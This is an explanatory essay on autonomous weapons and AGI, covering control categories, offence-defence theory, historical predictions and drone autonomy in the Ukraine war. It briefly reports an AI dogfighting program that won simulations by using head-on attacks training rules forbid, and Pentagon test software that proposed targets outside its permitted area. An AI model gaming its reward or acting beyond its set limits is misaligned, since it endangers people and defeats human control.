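# Autonomous weapons and AGI: would speed and swarms favour attack over defence?

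## What is the claim about AGI, autonomous weapons and attack?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning, research and command. Some writers on security expect that AGI in autonomous weapons would make attack easier than defence, because machines would decide faster than any human staff and fight in coordinated groups too large to stop. Others think defenders would gain as much or more. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "autonomous", "swarm", "offence" and even "attack" each have more than one meaning.

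### How much control a person keeps

Militaries usually classify these weapons more by what the human operator does than by how sophisticated the machine is. One much-quoted classification is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, matches the directive's categories to the "loop" phrases common in public debate.

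A weapon with a person in the loop engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile, which steers itself to a target that someone has picked. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.

With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that shoot at missiles seconds before they reach a ship, can work this way because nobody could approve each engagement in time. An earlier Department of Defense version of the directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against urgent threats and against saturation, where a defence faces more targets at once than it can engage. It did not allow them to select people as targets.

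When a person is out of the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

Sources differ on whether supervised weapons count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service applies the term "lethal autonomous weapon" only to weapons with no person in or on the loop. The directive's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes operator-supervised weapons, because they can select and engage targets without further input. Autonomous weapons are old and fairly common under the wider definition, at least for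 defending ships, but much rarer under the narrower one.

The same machine can also be used with different degrees of human control. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to attack, Just Security reports. So the degree of control is partly the user's choice, and the user could choose differently under pressure.

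Even when a person chooses the target, it can be unclear whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Suppose a brigade sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. International forums have no agreed definition to settle such cases. The American definition may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

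### Swarms, salvos and general intelligence

A salvo is many weapons launched together that do not coordinate in flight, while the machines in a swarm coordinate with one another in real time. If forty drones attack a harbour in a salvo and the defenders shoot down the only ten meant for a certain ship, that ship is safe, because the other thirty carry on towards the targets they had at launch. In a swarm, the survivors can reassign targets among themselves, including that ship. A raid by hundreds of drones is therefore not a swarm unless the drones coordinate, though it may well saturate a defence by numbers alone.

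Numbers are a large part of the argument for swarms. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that the value of swarms may lie in substituting quantity for quality (reported in Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*). Many cheap, expendable drones might attack an aircraft carrier from more directions or in more waves than its defences can manage. Coordination would help the drones attack in these ways, but their low cost has more to do with manufacturing.

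The AI in present weapons is narrow, meaning engineers have trained or programmed it for one task or a few. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself when it strikes its target, had terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. If the radio link failed, the drone could keep pursuing that target. Such software can be very good at its task but useless just outside it. Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that machine vision depends heavily on its training data, so a weapon that can recognise a tank in the open on a sunny day might miss one in fog or half behind a tree.

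An AGI would, by definition, handle an unfamiliar scene about as well as a person could. Without being on board a weapon, it could also plan a campaign, command the forces that carry it out, or design the next drone. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) sees two main ways in which an AGI might outperform people in war: it could make better decisions, and it would certainly make faster ones. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive well before AGI does. A fast and effective drone with narrow AI is therefore evidence of what speed can do, but not of how much general intelligence would add.

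### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance, loosely defined, is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Scholars of war care about it because, according to one influential theory, states arm faster and fight more readily when attack is easy.

Political scientists made the idea measurable by defining it as a ratio of costs. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a simple example that Sean Lynn-Jones gave in 1995. If a state must invest $3 million in its forces to successfully attack a defending state that has invested $1 million in its own, the balance is 3:1. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann propose nearly the same measure, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

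The numbers in Lynn-Jones's example are only an illustration. They happen to resemble an old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. But that rule concerns the concentration of forces at one spot, while the balance concerns total cost. The price of one drone compared with the price of the one missile that shoots it down is therefore a fairly poor measure of the balance, because the full comparison has to include the drones that failed, the factories, the radars and the crews.

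Ratios also help to distinguish a shift towards attack from offence dominance, in which an attacker can succeed while investing no more than the defender (a ratio of 1:1 or below). A weapon that cut the attacker's costs from $3 million to $2 million would shift the balance towards attack, but the attacker would still have to spend more than the defender. The full claim about AGI is that the balance would shift all the way to offence dominance.

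A single ratio leaves some things out. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, Lynn-Jones's definition implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, and Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason to assume that. The definition also treats success as all or nothing, which suits the conquest of a country better than damage to its power grid. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer a contest success function, a formula that calculates an attack's expected success from each side's investment.

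First-strike advantage is what a side gains by attacking first. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article laid much of the groundwork for the theory, discussed it as one component of the offence-defence balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann advise treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. If two hostile neighbours both park their aircraft in the open, whichever strikes first destroys much of the other's air force on the ground, so both have a reason to hurry. If both then build concrete shelters, they have less reason to hurry, but the cost of conquering either country may hardly change. Faster weapons might make attacks cheaper, or they might only increase the advantage of striking first, so each effect needs its own argument.

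Forecasts of the balance between attack and defence have a poor record. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that before the First World War most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted it far towards defence, and the years of trench warfare surprised the states involved.

### Two meanings of "attack"

The scholars who first wrote about the offence-defence balance were thinking of conquest, in which one state's army defeats another's and takes its land. Later writers extended the idea to other aims, especially cyberattacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept the extension and conclude that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. Two objectives come up constantly in the debate over autonomous weapons. One is to take and hold territory. The other is to get through a defence and destroy something,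 such as a ship, a radar or a power station.

A weapon can make targets easier to destroy and territory harder to take. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can strengthen Taiwan's position against China by raising an invader's losses and complicating its logistics, provided that Taiwan can buy them at a reasonable cost, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine to them. If a drone gets past a landing ship's guns and sinks the ship, that successful attack helps Taiwan defend itself, because the troops on board never come ashore. Drones that beat ships' defences more reliably therefore make an island harder to invade.

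Writers who do not separate destroying targets from taking ground can seem to contradict themselves. CWPS (2025), a blog that argues for stronger global governance, describes a new era in which cheap, precise drones guided by AI let offence dominate defence. But it also lists among the consequences a tentative stabilisation of hardened front lines on the ground, as in Ukraine, along with growing instability in air and cyber war. Both observations can be right only if "offence" means destroying targets, because taking ground has become harder where front lines have hardened.

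A weapon used for defence can still help the attacking side in a war. According to Kallenborn, armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly for tactical defence. Mines keep an enemy from crossing ground, and close-in guns and active protection systems stop projectiles aimed at a ship or vehicle. An invading force can bring the guns and protection systems with it. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a landing ship protects the ship and so helps the invasion continue.

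### The argument, step by step

The claim is that AGI would make attack dominant by letting attacks succeed at no greater cost than defence. AGI would let weapons, and the headquarters that direct them, decide faster than people can and coordinate in larger numbers than human controllers could handle. Weapons would also improve sooner, because a system capable of research could redesign a drone or its software soon after the enemy learned to counter the old version. According to the argument, defenders could not match this because they have to protect every point worth attacking, while the attacker chooses where to concentrate.

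The steps about speed, numbers and improvement concern what machines can do, and existing products already give some of them modest support. Anduril, for instance, advertises teams of low-cost autonomous systems under a single human operator. The argument depends most on the step about defenders, which compares two sides that may both have the technology. The argument holds only if attackers gain more from AGI than defenders do, and defenders can also decide quickly, coordinate their interceptors and redesign them. Kallenborn notes that cheap drones may overwhelm air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but that autonomy and AI can improve those same defences.

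That condition is easy to confuse with another one, that the attacker has AGI and the defender does not. A country with such a lead might win whether it attacked or defended, so its victories would not be evidence that attack had become easier than defence between equals.

CWPS accepts outright that speed and swarms would favour attack, and Scharre's point about large numbers of cheap drones is one of the better reasons to take that claim seriously. Weisiger disagrees most clearly. He grants that AGI-directed swarms might overwhelm local defences, but argues that every innovation in war prompts countermeasures and that well-supplied defensive positions using advanced AI would become even harder to take. Kallenborn finds considerations on both sides. Autonomous weapons may make wars cheaper to start, which helps attackers, but defenders can more easily arrange their own terrain to confuse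 the attacker's machines, and stationary weapons should cost less than mobile ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the answer to depend on scale. Larger swarms might help attackers at first and defenders later, if the numbers on both sides grow far enough.

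## Which intelligent weapons did earlier scientists predict?

Scientists have been predicting intelligent weapons since about 1900. Several described the machines fairly well but were badly wrong about how soon they would come or how they would affect war. The early predictions were also less favourable to attackers than today's argument is. The inventor Nikola Tesla wrote in 1900 that defence would always be stronger. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, presented machine intelligence as a way to hold off larger armies.

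### Tesla's boat and the machine with its own mind

In 1898, at an exhibition in Madison Square Garden in New York, Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled steel boat about four feet long. According to PBS's *Remote Control*, a radio pulse made a canister of metal powder conduct electricity, which moved a disc of electrical contacts forward one step. Each step set a new combination of rudder, propeller and lights. The mechanism then flipped the canister over to ready the powder for the next pulse. Visitors could also ask the boat questions, and Tesla gave the answers himself through the boat's signs, as he explained in *My Inventions VI* (1919).

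In his 1898 patent, *Method of and apparatus for controlling mechanism of moving vessels or vehicles*, Tesla listed uses from carrying letters to catching whales, but he thought the invention would matter most in war. He argued that such a certain and destructive weapon would help bring about peace. The US government was not interested, and Tesla recalled that one official in Washington burst out laughing. The Navy paid for some trials in 1916, but the money went to a competitor. According to PBS, radio-controlled weapons had little military importance until late in the twentieth century. That slightly understates their earlier importance, since a German radio-guided bomb sank the Italian battleship *Roma* in 1943, but even that was 45 years after Tesla's patent.

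The boat made no decisions. In *The Problem of Increasing Human Energy* (1900), an essay for *The Century Magazine*, Tesla wrote that such machines had only "borrowed minds", because each was in effect part of its distant operator. He expected to build one with its "own mind". It would need no operator, and would follow a preset course or obey orders given long in advance. It would distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not to do, and record impressions that changed how it acted later. Much of this would fit a modern autonomous weapon, and the last part describes machine learning. But Tesla gave no date and did not describe the plan he said he had conceived. His confidence came largely from a philosophical belief that he himself was an automaton responding to outside stimuli. He saw no reason why a machine with motors, steering and sense organs could not do the same.

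Tesla expected speed to become a main aim of weapon design and large, slow units to disappear. He thought fewer and fewer people would fight, until machines fought machines without bloodshed while the nations watched, and that peace would follow. *Popular Science Monthly* replied that potato races might do as well, and Electrical Age's *Nikola Tesla, His Work and Unfulfilled Promises* (1903) repeated the joke with approval. The serious objection behind the joke is that a country can lose its machines and still have people who can fight, so a battle between machines settles a war only if the loser chooses to accept the result.

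Tesla wrote in the same essay, "Defense will always have the advantage over attack," reasoning that it is easier to destroy than to build. He barely explained the connection, but presumably he meant that a defender can destroy the fleet an attacker had to build. By 1919, after the First World War, he no longer believed that his invention would abolish war. He warned that within a few years a country would be able to destroy a city at any distance, and that no power on earth could stop it. These views are compatible, because a harbour can be hard to capture even if a city is easy to destroy, but Tesla did not say how he reconciled them. Nuclear missiles made the warning largely true, decades later than he expected and without machine intelligence.

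### Wiener's machines that act too fast to correct

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a prototype for a defensive weapon, an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting civilians at home.

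His prediction about missiles was wrong. It fit the German V-2, which could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city. But later missiles became accurate enough to strike a particular ship or radar, and air-defence missiles now protect civilians from other missiles.

Wiener also supplied a mechanism that Tesla had left out. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, part of which is reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he described a fast computer as the central nervous system of an automatic machine. Artificial sense organs such as photoelectric cells would supply its input, and its output would drive motors. Other sensors would detect what the motors had done so that the computer could correct them. Autonomous weapons still broadly work this way.

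In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that machines could learn and act faster than people could follow. One of his examples was a checkers program that reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to features such as the number of pieces lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points while the country was destroyed.

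People might not notice such a mistake in time, because a fast machine may finish before anyone sees what it is doing and understands where that will lead. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall. An off switch would not solve the problem, because the operator might not know when to use it. Wiener was worried about what a fast machine might do to its own side. Attackers and defenders who rely on one both run this risk, so his point is separate from the claim that speed favours attack.

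Wiener gave no dates for these predictions, but he wrote in the article that some of his friends guessed a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. They were right, as the program Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. His idea of training machines through war games has also worked. In 2020 an AI trained in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights that DARPA organised. It relied partly on head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because they risk collision. This is a mild case of what Wiener feared, since the program did what the game rewarded and took risks that a real pilot would avoid. But no government has said that it lets a learning machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

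### DARPA's plan of 1983

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) suggested that machine intelligence developed over the next decade might allow the military to launch completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles on long reconnaissance and attack missions. The agency expected to spend about $600 million on this work in the first five years. The programme began with a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots (the Pilot's Associate) and a system to help an aircraft carrier group manage its battles.

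DARPA illustrated the need for intelligent machines with an example from a recent conflict. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side had the same radar and found that if four aircraft approached together and then suddenly split off in four directions, the radar would keep pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it into the computer. Programmers at home had to write and test new software and have it flown out to the radars, which took several days even as a crash effort. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises on the spot. It said they would give the United States new ways to defend against massed forces and could make a major war less likely.

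The computers of the 1980s were too slow. The land vehicle's vision system would need to process nearly 10 billion instructions a second, about ten times what supercomputers could then manage, Time reported. The existing prototype confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. The Pilot's Associate did better at first. In a simulated flight in March 1988, it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. But it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work, according to the Good Science Project's history of the three projects, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. This did not greatly worry the planners at the time because they expected faster computers, which largely arrived. The project still never produced a finished system, and by about 1991 it was clear that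 it would not.

Part of the trouble was how DARPA had sold the programme. Its director, Robert Cooper, believed Washington would pay only for specific military products with target dates. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought it foolish to promise them when the research was so uncertain. Cooper got the money, but work on the products had to begin at about the same time as the research they depended on. The Pilot's Associate team also had no authority over the people doing that research.

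The Pilot's Associate was also limited by its method. It consisted of five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Such rules work in situations the specialists thought of, so an enemy with a new trick could defeat them, much as the four aircraft defeated the radar. Modern machine learning handles variety better, within the limits of its training data.

The programme did produce useful results. By 1987 a speech system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90% accuracy, and the Navy used some of the battle-management software at its Pacific Fleet headquarters. DARPA was right about what machines would learn to do, but expected it two or three decades too early. Driverless vehicles first completed DARPA's long desert race in 2005.

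### Lem and the case for instinct

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem made nearly the opposite forecast in the same decade. His *Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century*, which appeared in English in 1986, is written as a summary of a history book from the future. In it, armies replace their costly aircraft and tanks, and then most of their soldiers, with swarms of tiny artificial insects that have something like instinct instead of intelligence. Lem argued that real insects navigate, build and fight with very small nervous systems, and that most of what a soldier does needs no more understanding than an insect has. A scattered swarm also has no worthwhile target for a nuclear bomb.

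If Lem was right, a weapon may not need general intelligence at all. The Harpy drone could hunt radars without understanding anything else about the war, and mines need even less. Many military tasks are like this. DARPA's radar story is the best reply, because an enemy who works out a fixed behaviour can exploit it for as long as it stays fixed. But the intelligence that fixes it can be somewhere else. The radar itself never became any cleverer, and people far away rewrote its software. An AGI that rewrote the software in minutes could give simple weapons much of the adaptability that DARPA wanted, provided that the new version reached them. (Whether general intelligence could fit on the weapon itself is a separate engineering question.)

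Lem was more accurate about the intelligence of future weapons than about their size. Today's drones have narrow abilities that resemble instinct, but the ones used most in combat are far bigger than insects. Very small aircraft carry too little energy to fly far or to fly against the wind for long.

### Swarms and small drones, 2014 to 2017

Paul Scharre took up the idea of insect-sized machines in *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He suggested that the United States could field billions of very cheap 3D-printed drones, but he set no date. That is still far off. Russia and Ukraine now make drones by the million, not the billion, and people fly most of them one at a time rather than as a swarm.

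In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers began signing a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. They thought such weapons would be practical within years, not decades. They also expected them to become cheap and common because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials.

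The signatories were broadly right about the timing. The parts needed, including small cameras, processors and software that recognises objects, were already on sale or soon would be. Their prediction was less daring than Tesla's or DARPA's, because weapons like the Harpy already existed. The new part was that the weapons would be cheap and would hunt people. Drones in general have become cheap, but armies have been slower to let them choose human targets.

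*Slaughterbots*, a short film that the institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2017, depicts a possible future in which palm-sized drones use face recognition to find and kill selected people. Unknown attackers send the drones against politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film only combines and miniaturises technologies that already existed.

Scharre was among the critics, although he had himself talked of billions of drones. He accepted that someone could build a small drone of this kind, but doubted that governments would mass-produce them for killing civilians or that terrorists could obtain thousands. He also pointed out that the film left out defences, some as simple as netting. Russell and three colleagues replied in 2018 that arms makers were already moving towards such weapons and that nobody had a dependable defence against large numbers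 of them. Scharre has been right so far, in that no attack on the film's scale is publicly known. Russell was right that the basic technologies existed, but making them work together reliably in a hand-sized drone is harder.

### The predictions in 2026

| Prediction | Date | What was missing | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: radio-controlled craft as weapons | 1898 | Reliable long-range radio control, and buyers | Yes, in large numbers |
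| Tesla: a machine with its "own mind" | 1900 | Computers and machine vision | Partly; weapons can find targets, but their judgement is narrow |
| Tesla: bloodless war between machines, then peace | 1900 | A reason for the loser to give up | No; he was wrong |
| Wiener: guided missiles useful only against civilians | 1947 | Accurate guidance, which he did not foresee | Accurate guidance exists, so he was wrong |
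| Wiener: fast machines that learn war from games | 1960 | Computing power and better learning methods | Yes, though not known to control nuclear launches |
| DARPA: self-driving land vehicle | 1983 | Computing power and machine vision | Yes on roads; less dependable on rough ground in combat |
| DARPA: pilot's assistant and battle management | 1983 | Fast, small computers and software that adapts | Yes, mostly as advice to people |
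| Lem: swarms of artificial insects | 1980s | Tiny motors and long-lasting power | The instinct exists, but not the insect armies |
| Scharre: billions of tiny drones | 2014 | Extremely cheap production and better batteries | No |
| Open letter: autonomous weapons within years | 2015 | Cheap parts combined in one weapon | Yes, though use against people remains limited |
| *Slaughterbots*: mass killing by palm-sized drones | 2017 | Reliable miniature weapons in large numbers | The basic technologies exist; no such attack is known |

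## How autonomous are the weapons in use in 2026?

People still steer most of the drones in combat in 2026. Software takes over for particular tasks, most often the last few hundred metres of an attack. Some ships' guns have chosen their own targets for decades, and at least one Russian drone probably does now. Small groups of drones have coordinated attacks in Ukraine, but nobody is known to have used a large swarm that plans its own operations. Much of the information comes from companies that sell these weapons, and many of the most impressive results come from trials without enemy fire.

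### Ship defences

The most autonomous weapons in common use are among the oldest. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has had on its ships since 1980, uses its own radar to search for missiles, identifies which objects threaten the ship, fires at them and checks whether it has hit. The crew decide when to switch it to automatic and can stop it, but they do not approve each target.

Simple rules are enough for this job, since hardly anything except a missile flies straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second. The rules can still fail in unusual situations. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. (Both crew members survived.)

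### Jamming and terminal guidance

Ships' guns were automated because people were too slow, but in Ukraine the main reason for automation is jamming. The pilot of a typical first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its video feed and steers it by radio into a target. A jammer drowns out the radio signal with noise, and the pilot loses the drone, often just before impact. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024, excited about the technology. He left six months later "a bit disillusioned" after finding how easily the enemy could jam it.

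Terminal guidance avoids the problem because the drone no longer needs the link once the pilot has picked a target. The drone then only steers itself to that target.

The American company Auterion demonstrated this on a Maryland farm in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. An operator looked at a British Cold War tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five points on it and pressed a button. Five small quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. The drones took off and flew in formation, but each then had its own point to hit, so the final attack was closer to a salvo than a swarm.

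Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones using the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, each drone attacking alone. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces would not comment on the claim.

There is fairly good evidence that terminal guidance helps. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that it raises the share of FPV drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, that estimate rests on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. It is therefore not a controlled comparison, and manufacturers have an interest in a high number. But armies have also adopted the technology widely. Axe reports that it spread to Ukrainian FPV drones in 2025 and to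 larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that since the spring the larger ones have struck Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

Early versions of the targeting software performed poorly. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software his unit had tried was "still raw" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground.

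Fibre-optic cable is the main alternative. The drone unwinds many kilometres of cable as it flies, and jammers cannot interrupt the signal inside. Russia scaled up this simpler solution while much of Ukraine's industry worked on terminal guidance. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, thought cable had proved far more effective. But each cable-guided drone still needs a pilot. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia's Rubicon drone unit prioritises killing Ukrainian drone operators. Autonomy could let one operator handle several attacks and work from farther away, while cable does little to help with either.

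Jamming also pushes defenders towards autonomy. Russia has begun to put jammers on its Shahed one-way attack drones to protect them from Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Ukraine shot down a Shahed in June with an interceptor that automated 95% of the task and needed one click from a person. The percentage depends on how one counts the steps, and it understates the person's role, because a person still made the decision to attack. Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the manufacturer went from prototype to success in combat in less than a year.

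### Navigation without satellite signals

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. Some drones therefore carry stored pictures of the terrain and compare them with images from their cameras. A person chooses the destination, and the drone works out its own position and route. Ukrainian drones use this method for short flights and for strikes deep inside Russia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

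Matching pictures works less well if the ground has changed, such as after a snowfall. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes such systems for Ukraine, described it as one of about three dozen parts that all have to work together, including flight controls and pressure sensors.

A drone that navigates this way can fly hundreds of kilometres without contacting anyone and still not decide what to attack. Many long-range drones fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch. They would hit the same spot even if the target had driven away, although they may look more autonomous than an FPV drone with terminal guidance.

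### Choosing a target

The next step is for the machine to pick the target. A small Swedish drone did this in a January 2026 test that became widely known only in September. People first defined the mission and drew the area on a map, which is the main qualification to the headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). Someone then pressed a button to start the mission. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), the drone detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. A pilot stayed connected throughout but never had to intervene.

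The test showed that a small aircraft can carry software that detects, ranks and attacks targets, but not how often the software would choose correctly among decoys, civilian cars and half-hidden vehicles. The test also did not include a real loss of contact with the drone. Machine selection of targets was not new, since the Israeli Harpy has picked out radars for decades. However, the Harpy detects a radar by its distinctive signal, while the Swedish drone had to recognise a vehicle by sight.

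Drones that recognise targets by sight still make serious mistakes. In June 2026 the Pentagon tested whether drones in Swarm Forge, a competition to develop autonomous swarms, could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. An official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota pickups in a desert. Human commanders rejected the targets. Misidentifying the vehicles was serious, and so was choosing targets outside the permitted area, because that limit is the main control a person keeps when a machine selects targets.

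Combat results are mixed as well. Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have made hundreds of strikes in Ukraine in which AI helped identify the target, and that a commander always checks the choice before an attack. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, was more optimistic, saying that his company's model identified Russian vehicles with more than 80% certainty and that its next version would match the best pilots. But that figure does not measure accuracy, because a model may assign high certainty to a decoy. Russian forces have also put tyres and new paint on parked aircraft to try to make them look unlike the images used in training.

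Russia has probably gone furthest in removing human operators from its weapons. Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted Russian V2U drones and found enough computing power to recognise targets, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones have also picked targets and flown through heavy jamming. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U is likely a fully autonomous weapon, and that Russia has kept developing and using it despite civilian casualties. The Institute for the Study of War described what seems to be the same drone in June 2025, when Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.

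This conflicts with Euromaidan Press's conclusion, based on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet. The physical evidence is stronger on whether they exist, because nobody can steer a drone that has no way of receiving orders. The interviews are better evidence about reliability. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said it was still extremely hard to make such systems dependable in large numbers. Russia could be using an undependable one anyway, since an army that cares less about hitting the wrong people can field autonomous weapons sooner.

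### Coordination among several drones

Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate attacks more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Cipher Brief in 2025. People set the target, and the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when, as *Drone Swarms Go to War* explains. Unlike the final attack in Maryland, this is clearly a swarm, because the drones adjust to one another. *Drone Swarms Go to War* also calls such swarms a battlefield staple, but that seems doubtful given about 100 uses in a war where both sides fly thousands of drones a day.

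Russia's V2U drones have flown in groups of two to six. Their wings have different colours, apparently so that the drones can recognise one another by sight. This method needs no radio, so jamming would not disrupt it.

The larger groups have mostly appeared in trials. In December 2025, Auterion flew eight FPV drones and two fixed-wing drones from different manufacturers as one formation in Munich, with human operators guiding them (Auterion, 2025). On January 13, 2026, a single operator in Florida sent three Auterion drones, this time carrying live explosives, against three inflatable tanks (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*). Meier told Resilience Media that the company had also demonstrated a swarm of 22 with the US Marine Corps.

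Defenders are developing swarms too. At a US Army event in 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) launched interceptors from trucks to form what it called a three-dimensional "wall" against an opposing swarm. Because the opposing drones were friendly, the test cannot show whether coordination would help attackers or defenders more.

### How many drones people still steer

Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes the share of its drones that people steer, but other figures give a rough idea. StrategyPage's *Winning* (April 2026) put the share of drones on fibre-optic cables at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia. People steer all of these. Most of the rest use radio, and Resilience Media reported around the end of 2025 that most FPV drones in Ukraine were still flown by single operators, one drone at a time.

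Autonomy kits are still few compared with the number of drones. The Pentagon ordered 33,000 kits from Auterion for Ukraine, which makes millions of FPV drones a year. If Ukraine makes three million, the order would equip about 1% of a year's production. Other companies make similar kits, so the total share must be higher, perhaps much higher after their rapid spread in 2026. But a pilot normally flies even a drone with terminal guidance until the last few hundred metres. People therefore probably steer the large majority of short-range drones for most of the flight, though the share they fly all the way to impact is probably falling.

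### How many drones one person can supervise

The number of drones that one person can handle depends mainly on how much the person has to decide about each.

| What one person does | Drones | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Steers an FPV drone | 1 | Combat in Ukraine |
| Directs drones at three separate targets | 3 | Auterion's live-fire trial, January 2026 |
| Marks five points on a tank | 5 | Auterion's display, 2026 |
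| Oversees drones that operate automatically | 10 | Company trial reported by Janes, August 2025 |
| Gives general orders to a swarm | 110 | DARPA trial, 2021 |
| Supervises a swarm | 200 | Reported Chinese trial |

The trial with ten drones used software from MARSS. The company's founder, Johannes Pinl, told Janes that in Ukraine there was still really one pilot for each drone. A more ambitious Swedish programme with the arms company Saab is meant to let soldiers control 100 drones at once.

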